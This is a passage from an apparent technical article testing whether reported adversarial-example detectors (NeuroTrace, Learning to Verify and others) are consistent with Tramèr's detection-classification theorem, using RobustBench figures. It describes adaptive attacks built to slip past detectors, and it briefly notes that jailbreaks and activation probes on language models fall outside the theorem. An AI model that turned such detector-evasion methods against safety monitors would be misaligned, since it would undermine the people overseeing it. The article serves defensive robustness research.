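| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
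| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |

All six detectors fail the check. Of the full set of 14, 12 imply a classifier better than the best one known at the time. Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art. That overstates the gap for Feinman and colleagues' detector (43% against 36%) and for one ImageNet detector (7% against 5%). The two that pass are Odds, which uses the logits, and a method based on which pixels the network relies on.

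JTLA's MNIST result is the clearest sign of a weak test. A budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 6 with a genuine 5, which no detector should reject. The JTLA evaluation used an adaptive attack, but it can't have been close to the strongest possible.

Most of the other tests used only attacks aimed at the classifier. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case, though some of the designers may not have meant them that way. A detector that catches 99% of a few fixed attacks doesn't contradict the theorem unless someone claims it would catch every attack of the same size.

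DkNN wasn't one of the 14. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, Sitawarin and Wagner's attack made DkNN give a wrong label with credibility above its threshold for about 23% of MNIST images, and DkNN rejected or mislabelled 9% of clean ones. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about 77%, which would be unremarkable for an MNIST classifier at a budget of 0.1.

### How robust classifiers are now

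The check depends on current figures for classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In April 2026 its top entry was Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The leaderboard lists 44.04% robust accuracy for a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' original method. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first.

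Another entry, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduces this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the higher figure when naming the most robust model. Evaluations can therefore overestimate the robustness of classifiers too, though here only by about two percentage points. Bunzel's averages are much lower on harder datasets, at 32% for 38 CIFAR-100 models (8/255) and 47% for 30 ImageNet models (4/255).

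To check a detector at 8/255, one needs a classifier's accuracy at 4/255, which RobustBench doesn't list for CIFAR-10. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured accuracy under PGD at several budgets. Their results for a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image network, were:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
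| Ordinary | 95.4% | 50.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial at 4/255 | 90.9% | 86.7% | 81.9% | 68.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial at 8/255 | 86.4% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 68.2% | 45.1% |

Better networks than these are available. Tramèr cites a 2021 classifier with about 79% accuracy at 4/255. In the last row of the table, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 recovers 56% of the accuracy that the larger attack removed. If the same were true of the leaderboard's top network, its accuracy at 4/255 would be about 85%. This is only an estimate, but the true figure must lie between the network's 73.71% at 8/255 and its 93.68% on clean images.

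Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation. In a small study, they estimated that people also reach only about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looks like its original class. A CIFAR-10 detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier more accurate than people at 8/255.

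### Two detectors from 2026

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records which parts of a network are active for an input and how they are connected, then trains a graph network to recognize attacks from this record. On CIFAR-10, the detector is more than 96% accurate on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so its false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to less than 8%. The classifier's clean error is about 5%, so the formula gives a robust accuracy of at least 87%.

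The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of up to 0.3, or about 76/255. If the result held for worst-case attacks, it would imply a classifier with 87% accuracy at half that budget, 38/255. The best classifier has less than 74% accuracy at 8/255, so a worst-case claim would fail the check by a wide margin. But the detector was trained and tested on the same fixed attacks, so its results are evidence only about attacks like those.

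In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) test their detector against attackers who know how it works. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, called the verifier, to check its predictions. For each class, they also choose up to 256 late-layer activations that best separate genuine members from adversarial examples aimed at that class. The normal values of these activations form the class's signature.

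During training, an attack looks for an altered image $u$ that minimises

$$J_f(u, r) - \lambda_v J_g(u, y) + \lambda_s G(u, r)$$

where $J_f$ and $J_g$ are the losses of the classifier and the verifier. The first term pushes the classifier towards a wrong class $r$, and the second pushes the verifier away from the true class $y$. The last term is a penalty $G$ that falls as the image's activations come to resemble the signature of class $r$. The verifier then learns to give these images their true labels.

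The signatures aren't needed after training. For each input, the detector computes a score, which is one minus the verifier's probability for the class the classifier predicted. If the classifier predicts "gibbon" and the verifier gives "gibbon" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9. The detector rejects the input if its score is above the 95th percentile of scores for clean images with the same prediction.

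On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the classifier's clean error was 7.02%, the false-alarm rate was 5.55%, and 57.23% of successful adaptive attacks got past the detector. The formula gives

$$1 - (0.0702 + 0.0555 + 0.5723) \approx 0.30$$

This implies a classifier with 30% accuracy at 4/255, far below the 79% already achieved in 2021, so the detector easily passes the check. Passing makes the result believable but doesn't show that the defence is strong. The true robust accuracy could be lower than 30%, because each attack targeted only one assigned class, while a real attacker could try all nine wrong ones.

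The detector still did much better than simpler ones under the same kind of test. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked softmax confidence and a simplified Mahalanobis score directly, at least 99% of successful attacks got past each. Nearly all of the verifier's advantage came from training on adaptive attacks, since 99.8% of attacks got through without it. The signatures improved the verifier's clean accuracy but made detection worse, letting through 57% of attacks compared with 51% for a version without them.

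Adversarial training alone may be about as robust as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector. Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18, the same type of network, and got 43% accuracy at 8/255 without rejecting anything. Based on Vashagh and Razavi-Far's figures, the detector gets roughly 40% at best. It does better on clean images, accepting and correctly labeling at least 87% of them, compared with 84% for Hou and Liu's network. But 96% of successful Carlini-Wagner-style attacks on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0 got past the detector.

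A perfect detection rate can also be consistent with the theorem. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) proves that its detector rejects every successful $\ell_2$ attack within the budget, for networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs. A detector can get such a guarantee by rejecting every input whose top class leads by too little. This may also reject many clean images, each of which counts as an error under Tramèr's definition.

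### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for a task that has no fast, robust classifier. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues construct a task that has a robust classifier, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn one. A robust detector for that task would imply only a slow robust classifier, which wouldn't contradict their result. Tramèr doubts that classifying photographs is such a task, because human vision seems to be fast and robust.

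Extra computation during classification may also help more than Tramèr expects. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that for some tasks a defence that does more computation after seeing the input is stronger than any fixed model. But these are specially constructed generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, and the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. The result doesn't establish this for image classification.

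Another gap is that robust error counts bad inputs that no attacker could find in practice. A detector might be secure only because its weaknesses are too hard to find, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Gluch and colleagues instead study attackers and defenders with limited computing power. They show that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all much weaker attackers or a single attack that beats all much weaker defenders. Here, "much weaker" means having roughly the square root of the other side's resources. The result doesn't establish which of the two holds for photographs.

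The factor of two also gives detection a real advantage. If the estimate of 85% at 4/255 is right, a slow detector built from the top classifier would have 85% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 74% for the classifier alone. The theorem also doesn't limit how well a detector can do against attackers who don't know the detector exists.

The theorem doesn't cover some attacks because they have no suitable measure of distance. In a patch attack, for example, the attacker can change the pixels inside a patch of the image however they like, and researchers usually measure the attack by the patch's area. This measure violates the triangle inequality, because two small patches in opposite corners produce an image that no single small patch could produce from the original.

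Text raises a similar problem because the number of substituted words doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. One substitution can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. The number of substitutions is still a proper distance, so a detector robust to any four would imply a classifier robust to any two. But a small limit on substitutions doesn't cover jailbreaks, since the attacker writes the whole prompt.

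The activation probes used on language models don't fit Tramèr's definition of a detector either, because a probe is a classifier and doesn't check another classifier's label. For models that generate text, the link between detecting an attack and answering correctly may not hold at all. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that, for some generative tasks, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's answer.
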